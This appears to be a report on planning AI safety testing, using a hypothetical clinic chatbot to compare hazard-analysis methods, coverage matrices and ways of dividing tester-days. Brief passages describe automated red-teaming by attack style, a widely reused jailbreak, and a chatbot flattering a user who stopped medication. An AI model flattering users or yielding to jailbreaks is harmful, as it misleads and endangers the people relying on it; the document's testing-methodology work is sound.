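*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* uses STPA in a similar way, treating the clinician and the diagnostic program as parts of one system. It covers harm from misleading explanations and excessive trust as well as from wrong predictions. In radiotherapy, which has used hazard analysis for longer, teams often combine methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, which start from an unwanted outcome and trace the combinations of events that could cause it. Nine of these studies combined fault trees with FMEA, and two used fault trees alone.

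Language models could reduce the labour. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried STPA with ChatGPT on an emergency braking system and on software for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT could be inadequate without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts. ChatGPT's results also tended to be less comprehensive, which is a serious weakness when the purpose is to find omissions.

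Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now use them in more elaborate ways. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had a team of medical physicists, engineers and software developers use four models to look for failures that experts might have missed in a radiotherapy planning system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which language models draft an STPA. Its makers then ran the tool on its own design, because a hazard-analysis tool that overlooks hazards is itself dangerous. If the clinics used a model to draft their map, it might overlook the same problems as the model behind the chatbot.

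### Exploring one characteristic at a time

STPA works best when analysts can say who controls what. That is harder for a general-purpose model, which people may use for almost anything. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore start from characteristics of the AI system, which they call aspects. The aspects fall into four groups:

- capabilities, such as planning or persuasion;
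- domain knowledge, such as pharmacology;
- affordances, the tools and surroundings that let the system act;
- impact domains, the people and institutions that it could affect.

These groups divide into narrower aspects and then into individual hazards, with five levels in all. The hazards listed on the lowest level are only examples, and assessors have to add their own using three kinds of analysis. Each analysis reveals something new about the clinics' chatbot.

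In a bottleneck analysis, assessors imagine one aspect of the system at its highest plausible level and hold everything else fixed. For calendar access, they would ask what could happen if the chatbot could make unlimited bookings. Somebody could use false names to fill every appointment for a month. Unlike the failed booking considered in the FMEA, this problem arises when every booking succeeds.

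A competence-incompetence analysis separates harms a system causes by failing from those it causes by succeeding. For example, the chatbot might fail by inventing an appointment, or it might become so good at calming people that they stop seeing doctors. Wisakanto and colleagues consider harms from competence harder to predict because ordinary measures of accuracy don't reveal them.

Aspect interaction analysis looks for failures that arise when several aspects of a system act together. Suppose the clinics tell the chatbot to reduce missed appointments. It remembers who has missed one before and offers the popular evening slots to more reliable patients, so people who work irregular shifts wait longest. Testing the memory for privacy leaks and the calendar for faults would not reveal this problem.

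Impact domains also include effects that no single conversation shows. If the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a week, and an update makes it recommend a doctor in 15% of them instead of 10%, the clinics will have 1,000 more patients looking for appointments. Each recommendation may be reasonable, but together they could delay treatment for people who need it more.

After identifying hazards, assessors trace how each could lead to harm and estimate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They record their assumptions so that others can dispute them. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this method covers more risks in less depth. An experienced pharmacologist would probably find more dangerous answers about drugs than an assessor working through the whole taxonomy, but would have less reason to consider problems outside pharmacology, such as those involving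 evening appointments.

### What the EU code asks developers to identify

The clinics can choose among these methods, but the developer of the model they use may have to follow a legal procedure. The EU's Code of Practice, which supplied the categories for *Bench-2-CoP*, is voluntary and dates from July 2025. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to assess four systemic risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

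Developers also have to look for systemic risks beyond those four. They list risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then consider each risk's nature and sources, such as the model's capabilities and tendencies, and decide which risks are systemic. For every systemic risk, they write scenarios of how it could occur.

A mistake by one clinic's chatbot would not be a systemic risk. The case is less clear if hundreds of health services use the same model and it plays down heart attack symptoms in women. This would affect public health on a large scale, but the code also ties systemic risks to a model's most advanced capabilities, and a developer could argue that poor medical judgement is a weakness, not an advanced capability. The procedure therefore requires developers to look beyond the four named risks but leaves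 them considerable freedom over what they add.

### Searching for failures that nobody listed

Developers can also search for failures by experiment. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) fills a grid with prompts, sorted by type of risk and style of attack, such as role play or misspelling. With six risks and five styles, the clinics would have 30 cells. A program takes a prompt from one cell, has a language model rewrite it to suit another, and sends the new prompt to the chatbot. A judge compares the reply with the most harmful one so far for the second cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful reply.

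This avoids a weakness of counting successful attacks, which is that a tenth insult in the same cell raises the count without adding coverage. But none of the 30 cells would contain the clinics' patient with chest pain, because he isn't attacking anything. If the developers already suspected the memory, they could add a third dimension to the grid for whether it is empty or full, which would give them 60 cells and a better chance of finding his case.

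A full cell may also contain only one successful prompt, which gives little evidence about other failures of the same type. RainbowPlus, a 2025 successor, stores several prompts in each cell. Auditor agents such as Petri differ more from the original idea because they can follow a map, as in the 205-statement study, without fixing the details of each scenario in advance.

Language models can write tests as well as attacks. Perez and colleagues discovered sycophancy using tests written by a model. The clinics could ask a model for 500 messages from patients who play down serious symptoms. Somebody should still compare these with real messages, because the model might write "chest pain" every time, while real patients complain of a tight band around the ribs or a bad night's sleep.

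Reports of past failures provide some of that realism. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classifies 499 publicly reported incidents by the harm, how it happened and who suffered it. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes a classification by the research organisation MITRE, based on 135 incidents with chatbots. But public reports rarely allow researchers to examine the system's parts. The clinics might read that another chatbot recommended a dangerous dose without learning whether its memory, model or instructions were at fault.

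Incident reports also omit harm that nobody noticed or wanted to make public. People who might suffer such harm can sometimes describe it in advance. The 15 artists in the text-to-image study cared about creativity, access to artistic tools and their reputations, and the researchers used these concerns to define the losses in their STPA. At the clinics, a woman with a violent partner might point out that he reads her phone. An appointment reminder could therefore put her in danger even if the chatbot sent it to the right person at the right time.

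The clinics' developers now have many more tests to consider than the three they planned:

| Method | A failure it added | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of risks | A patient asks for advice in an emergency instead of calling an ambulance | Describe emergencies in ordinary words and check the first reply |
| FMEA | An allergy disappears from memory | Mention an allergy, shorten the conversation, then ask about a medicine |
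| STPA | An old complaint disguises a new emergency | Store a harmless explanation, then describe urgent symptoms |
| Aspect-oriented analysis | Reliable patients get all the evening appointments | Give simulated patients different histories and compare the slots they receive |
| People affected | A reminder reveals a visit to a violent partner | Check whether patients can turn off or disguise reminders |

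The methods can overlap in the failures they find. A good FMEA team might have thought of the reminder, and a patient might have thought of the lost allergy. The example was also invented to show each method's strengths, so it isn't a fair comparison.

### What a map leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that they can include only the failures people can imagine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that classical risk assessment, developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries, assumes that analysts can broadly identify failures in advance. If they can't, a grid with no empty cells may show only that testers have covered the categories its author chose.

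Broad categories make this problem harder to see. "Lack of capability or robustness" could include the lost allergy, the missing appointment and probably most of the failures people will report. A list with such a broad category is unlikely to miss a failure, but it gives testers little idea of what to try. More detailed lists are more useful but also more likely to omit something.

The objection is right about failures that no one has any reason to suspect, but it is weaker against failures that combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Everyone involved with the clinics' chatbot knows about heartburn, heart attacks and calendars. The danger comes from a particular sequence, and STPA gives analysts a reason to look for such sequences. The language filter's removal of new English words is a real example of a failure that people found through a systematic procedure and had not seen in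 any published list.

A map also makes omissions easier to notice and dispute. Slattery and colleagues compared 74 documents using the same 24 subdomains and showed how rarely such lists mention interacting AI systems, which a reader could not have learned from any one of them. AIR 2024 also used a comparison to show that no company's policy covered the disempowerment of workers. If the clinics publish their map, a nurse can object that it has no row for patients who use the chatbot on someone else's behalf. She would find it much harder to raise that objection if the clinics said only that the chatbot had passed extensive safety tests.

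Mapping possible failures only helps if someone outside the team reads the map and the developers are willing to change it. A confidential map that satisfies a compliance department could make matters worse by making an incomplete search look complete. Even outside review can't reveal a failure that every reader also overlooks.

Researchers could test these methods on past incidents to measure how often they miss failures. They could find analysts who don't know about an incident, give them a description of the system as it was beforehand, and ask them to map its possible failures. Judges would then check whether the map specifically included the failure that occurred. "The model may behave badly" should not count as predicting that ChatGPT would congratulate someone for stopping their medication, but "the model may praise a dangerous decision because users reward agreement" should. For well-known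 incidents, the analysts would have to be people who hadn't followed the news, and language models would be poor substitutes if their training data included reports of what happened.

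## Dividing testing effort across the map

A thorough map will list more tests than a developer can run. To choose among them, the developer can turn the map into a coverage matrix, with possible failures in the rows and conditions of use in the columns. Here is part of one for the clinics' chatbot, with invented entries:

| Failure | Single question | Long conversation | With stored memory | While booking |
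|---|---|---|---|---|
| False medical statement | Tested | Partly tested | Untested | Untested |
| Missed emergency | Partly tested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Another patient's records revealed | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly tested | Untested |

Two cells are not applicable because the chatbot can't access any records without its memory or the calendar. The developers should write that reason down, since an update could make it false.

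Teams also need a standard for when a risk category counts as "tested". Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a successor to the AIR 2024 benchmark, divides risk into 335 categories, and its evaluation used eight prompts for each (two prompts in four languages). Even if we treat the translations as independent, eight safe replies are compatible with a harm rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, so "partly tested" would be a fairer mark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores, but only because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A matrix should therefore record whether testers examined the model, its filters or both.

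Each cell also needs one owner, even if several people work on it, so that no team assumes another has run the test. Similarly, developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risks and giving those people appropriate resources, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that senior managers should oversee this where appropriate.

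Finally, the developers weigh each cell by severity (how bad the failure would be), exposure (how often users would meet the situation) and doubt (how likely it is that the cell contains a failure nobody has found). Not every developer records these judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one company's framework implicitly prioritised severe harms but did not indicate whether the company scored them for severity or probability.

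### Weighing tests by real use

Developers can estimate exposure from records of how people use chatbots. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a simple way to combine such records with test results:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The first factor is the share of harmful test requests that the model doesn't refuse, and the second is the share of real messages that contain such requests. The researchers applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024:

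| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Calibrated frequency per 1,000 messages | Figure in the paper's main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence, but its appendix lists them correctly. Multiplying the main table's figures gives about 9 for sexual content and 1.5 for violence, which also puts sexual content first. A developer who relied on the main table's results would spend extra days on sexual content instead of violence.

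The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, while the calibrated frequencies differ about a thousandfold. Most of that difference comes from prevalence, so the source of the prevalence figures matters. They come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which offered free, anonymous access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Anonymity probably attracted people who wanted sexual content. One jailbreak for writing erotic stories appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

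Zhao and colleagues ran the same classifier on ShareGPT, another collection of conversations, and it flagged only 0.08% as sexual. Using that figure lowers the calibrated frequency for sexual content from 11.5 to about 0.16 per 1,000. The rate for self-harm in ShareGPT rounds to zero, so a developer who used that rate would give self-harm no weight. The clinics should use messages from their own patients if they can get permission.

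The measure also ignores severity. One reply that helps someone make a biological weapon could do more harm than millions of unwanted erotic stories, but requests for such help are so rare that their calibrated frequency would be close to zero. The measure also misses harm that begins with a request the chatbot has no reason to refuse, such as a question from a patient who mistakes a heart attack for heartburn.

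The researchers acknowledge the problem with severity and suggest multiplying by it too. For example, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply 3.65 million queries a year by a 1% share of jailbreak attempts, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or payment, and typical damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they report as roughly $10,000.

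However, they took the typical award from the middle of a logarithmic scale, and some awards were in the millions. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread they report, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. A typical case is a poor guide to severity when a few cases cause most of the harm, as with catastrophic risks.

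Exposure can also help an outside institute decide whose model to test first. In another illustration, the same researchers tested how models reply to teenagers who have injured themselves in a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases. But they estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assumed ChatGPT had 59% of the relevant users and Claude 3%. These figures are rough estimates of exposure and don't count injured teenagers.

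### Where the next day should go

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for something with limited time, provides a rule for using these weights. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the rule as putting effort wherever the rate of return is currently highest. Searching a place lowers the return there until another place is equally promising, and searchers then divide their time between the two.

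For AI testing, the value of the next day in a cell is severity × exposure × doubt × the chance that a day's work would find the failure if it exists. The clinics might estimate these for three cells:

| Cell | Severity | Exposure per 1,000 conversations | Doubt | Chance of finding it in a day | Value of the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency, with stored memory | 100 | 2 | 60% | 10% | 12 |
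| False medical statement, single question | 20 | 300 | 5% | 2% | 6 |
| Another patient's records revealed, while booking | 30 | 10 | 20% | 5% | 3 |

The next day should go to missed emergencies, even though patients would encounter that situation least often. If the testers find nothing there for 12 days, their doubt should fall from 60% to about 30%. The value of another day there is then just below 6, so they should switch to false medical statements.

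Some cells also cost more per day to test than others, so the developer should compare value per dollar. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one outside team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test certain cyber skills responsibly. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

A simpler case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a developer has 60 tester-days to divide between two areas with weights of 10 and 1. Each area contains one failure, and testers find it at a rate of 0.05 a day, as in the ten-area example. A day in the heavier area is worth more until testers have spent ln(10) / 0.05, or about 46, days there. They then split the remaining 14 days equally, for a total of about 53 days in the heavier area and 7 in the lighter one.

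If people disagree about the weights, the plan changes as follows:

| Ratio of the weights | Days in the heavier area | Days in the lighter area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 to 1 | 41 | 19 |
| 10 to 1 | 53 | 7 |
| More than about 20 to 1 | 60 | 0 |

A compromise can come close to the best result even when people disagree about priorities. Suppose one group thinks one area is 10 times as important as another, while a second group thinks the two are equally important. If the developer plans as though the first area were three times as important, it gets about 97% of the best achievable result if the first group is right and 96% if the second is. People who agree on which area matters more can therefore stop debating the exact ratio fairly early.

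A disagreement about which area matters more is worse. If each group thinks its own area deserves ten times the weight, following the wrong group yields only 40% of the best result, while an even split yields 89% whichever group is right. The calculation doesn't show which group that is. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes the chance of success that searchers believe they have from their real chance. The optimal plan maximises the believed chance, but the real chance can be poor if their beliefs are wrong.

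The rule can also favour areas that testers already know how to test. If they had almost no method for the heavier area and found failures there at a rate of only 0.001 a day, the best plan would be to spend 27 days on it and 33 on the lighter area. The developer might gain more by spending some of those 27 days building a better test.

### Days for failures nobody listed

A failure that isn't on the map has no weight, so the marginal rule never assigns it any testing time. The developer therefore has to reserve some days for open-ended search before dividing the rest.

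Because returns diminish, reserving a share of testing days for open search reduces the expected value of findings on the map by a smaller share. If the developer in the two-area example reserves 9 of its 60 days, or 15%, and divides the other 51 by the same rule, the expected value of what it finds in the two areas falls by less than 4%. There is no established figure for the right share. A developer could start with about 15% and adjust it by comparing how many serious failures testers find per day in open search and on the map.

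The reserve needs protection from urgent work, since any listed test will look more useful than an afternoon of unplanned conversation. Testers using it should also be free to choose what they look for as well as how they test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes evaluations by outside laboratories as open-ended because the laboratories apply their own methods, but each evaluation concerns a particular capability or risk, so a biosecurity laboratory, for example, still has no reason to check whether the model flatters people.

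Each new risk that testers find should get a row and an owner. The map also needs regular updates from outside sources. *AIR-BENCH Live* searched recent laws and policies and found 21 categories to add to the 314 in AIR 2024. The additions include the theft of model weights and autonomous cyber-attacks. A language model did much of the searching and sorting, with human review. Searching laws and policies catches new risks after regulators have written about them, but open search might catch them earlier.

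### Who should do the testing

The smallest change is to keep the specialists and add a coordinator who is responsible for the matrix. The coordinator assigns the cells that fall between specialities and needs the authority to move testers from one area to another. The specialists already know their areas, so they don't need days to learn them. But one person's idea of what matters can shape the whole plan.

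OpenAI's account of testing GPT-5 comes fairly close. The company coordinated outside assessments of several subjects, including long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. But the account doesn't include a matrix of the testers' combined coverage, so readers can't see which areas went untested.

Mixed teams make the most sense for cells that need two kinds of expertise at once. A developer might need them for only the four or five pairs of areas with the highest weights. The clinics could have a doctor and a software engineer spend two days together looking for emergencies that the chatbot's memory makes harder to recognize. Microsoft's AI Red Team applies this idea on a larger scale, with a broad remit and outside specialists.

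Rotation, in which testers move between areas every few months, brings in people who haven't yet learned what to ignore. But testers must learn a new area each time they move, which may be practical for bias and privacy but not for biological weapons. An easier option is to rotate the transcripts instead of the people. OpenAI's account doesn't mention rotation, and the case for using it in AI testing still rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

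Developers also have to decide which testing work to give to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes three roles for them: checking the developer's own tests, examining the same claims with different methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In the first role, reviewers can look at what the tests cover and recommend scenarios to close gaps, which is the closest thing in these documents to an outside check on a coverage matrix.

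Some tests are easier for the developer to run than for outsiders. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it wanted to know how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for misuse. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review the methods. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. Governments may be better placed to test in classified areas.

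Overlap between testers can be useful if it is intentional. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists several of OpenAI's outside testers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both covered cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the areas Microsoft's AI Red Team covered included psychosocial harm. Two institutes testing the same cells can check each other's results, and the overlap in their findings could help estimate how many failures remain. But a third tester would probably add more by testing a cell that nobody has examined.

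Outside evaluators often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 and SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5. Outside evaluators may also start too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that harm no longer depends mainly on external release, and some evaluators want to test models during training. The attack on Hugging Face supports their view, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. A large developer's matrix should therefore include a column for models that only its own staff use.

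### The case for concentrating

One objection to covering the whole map is that it dilutes expertise. Depth does matter in some areas. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK institute in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that stopped this test at a smaller budget to cover other parts of the map would have underestimated the danger.

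But the marginal rule doesn't require testing every cell. If the lighter area in the two-area example took 8 days to learn, 7 days of testing there would find nothing, and the best plan would be to put all 60 days into the heavier area. When learning takes time, a developer has to compare whole blocks of days, because the first day in a new area will always look worthless.

A matrix can also become a form that people fill in to satisfy a manager or regulator. The perfect scores that came from filters would have turned two columns green without testing the models. Averages can also hide gaps. *AIR-Bench 2024* found that Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of request for political persuasion but not requests for political advertisements. An empty exercise is easier to spot if each cell must include the number of trials, the date and the system version, and if an outside reviewer can downgrade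 a mark. These measures won't help much if managers reward people for the number of cells they complete.

The most serious objection is that some risks deserve nearly all the effort because they are catastrophic. If a model could help cause a pandemic, the possible deaths outweigh almost any number of rude or biased replies. Testing before release also matters more for harms that developers can't reverse. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a developer couldn't recall a pathogen after its release. Developers can't rely on records of ordinary use to reveal these risks either, because a single case may be the disaster.

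This is a good reason to give catastrophic risks most of a small budget, but a weaker reason to give them all of a large one. Suppose one area has 1,000 times the weight of another. A developer with 60 tester-days should spend them all on the heavier area. But after about 138 days there, a day in the lighter area becomes equally valuable, so a developer with 500 days should spend about 319 on the heavier area and 181 on the lighter one. These figures depend on returns diminishing at the assumed rate, and the cybersecurity test shows that returns may diminish more slowly. Even so, a company with hundreds of testers has less justification for leaving cells empty than a chain of clinics does.

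The value of further testing also depends on who else is testing. If two governments already test whether a model can help with biological weapons, another day of the developer's time on that subject may find less. Some common harms are also irreversible for the person who suffers them. If a teenager dies after a chatbot gives bad advice, the harm is serious and the next update can't repair it.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a related case for concentrating testing effort. It recommends that AI red teams, like cybersecurity teams, study likely attackers and rank weaknesses by risk and likelihood of exploitation. That suits cyber misuse well, but a plan for all testing also has to cover harms that involve no attacker.

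A developer should state what it leaves out. Only about a third of the 210 reviewed benchmarks include such a statement. In a footnote to its 2026 playbook, OpenAI says that the document doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and that this needs more work. Readers then know not to rely on the playbook for that purpose, and another organisation can take up the problem.

The clinics could do the same. They might record in their matrix that nobody has tested the chatbot in Polish, because none of the testers speaks it, and that the chatbot will refer Polish speakers to a receptionist until somebody has. The decision may still be wrong, and patients could reasonably complain about it. If the developers had never thought about Polish, the cell would be just as empty, but the chatbot would answer Polish speakers anyway, and nobody would know there was a decision to question.
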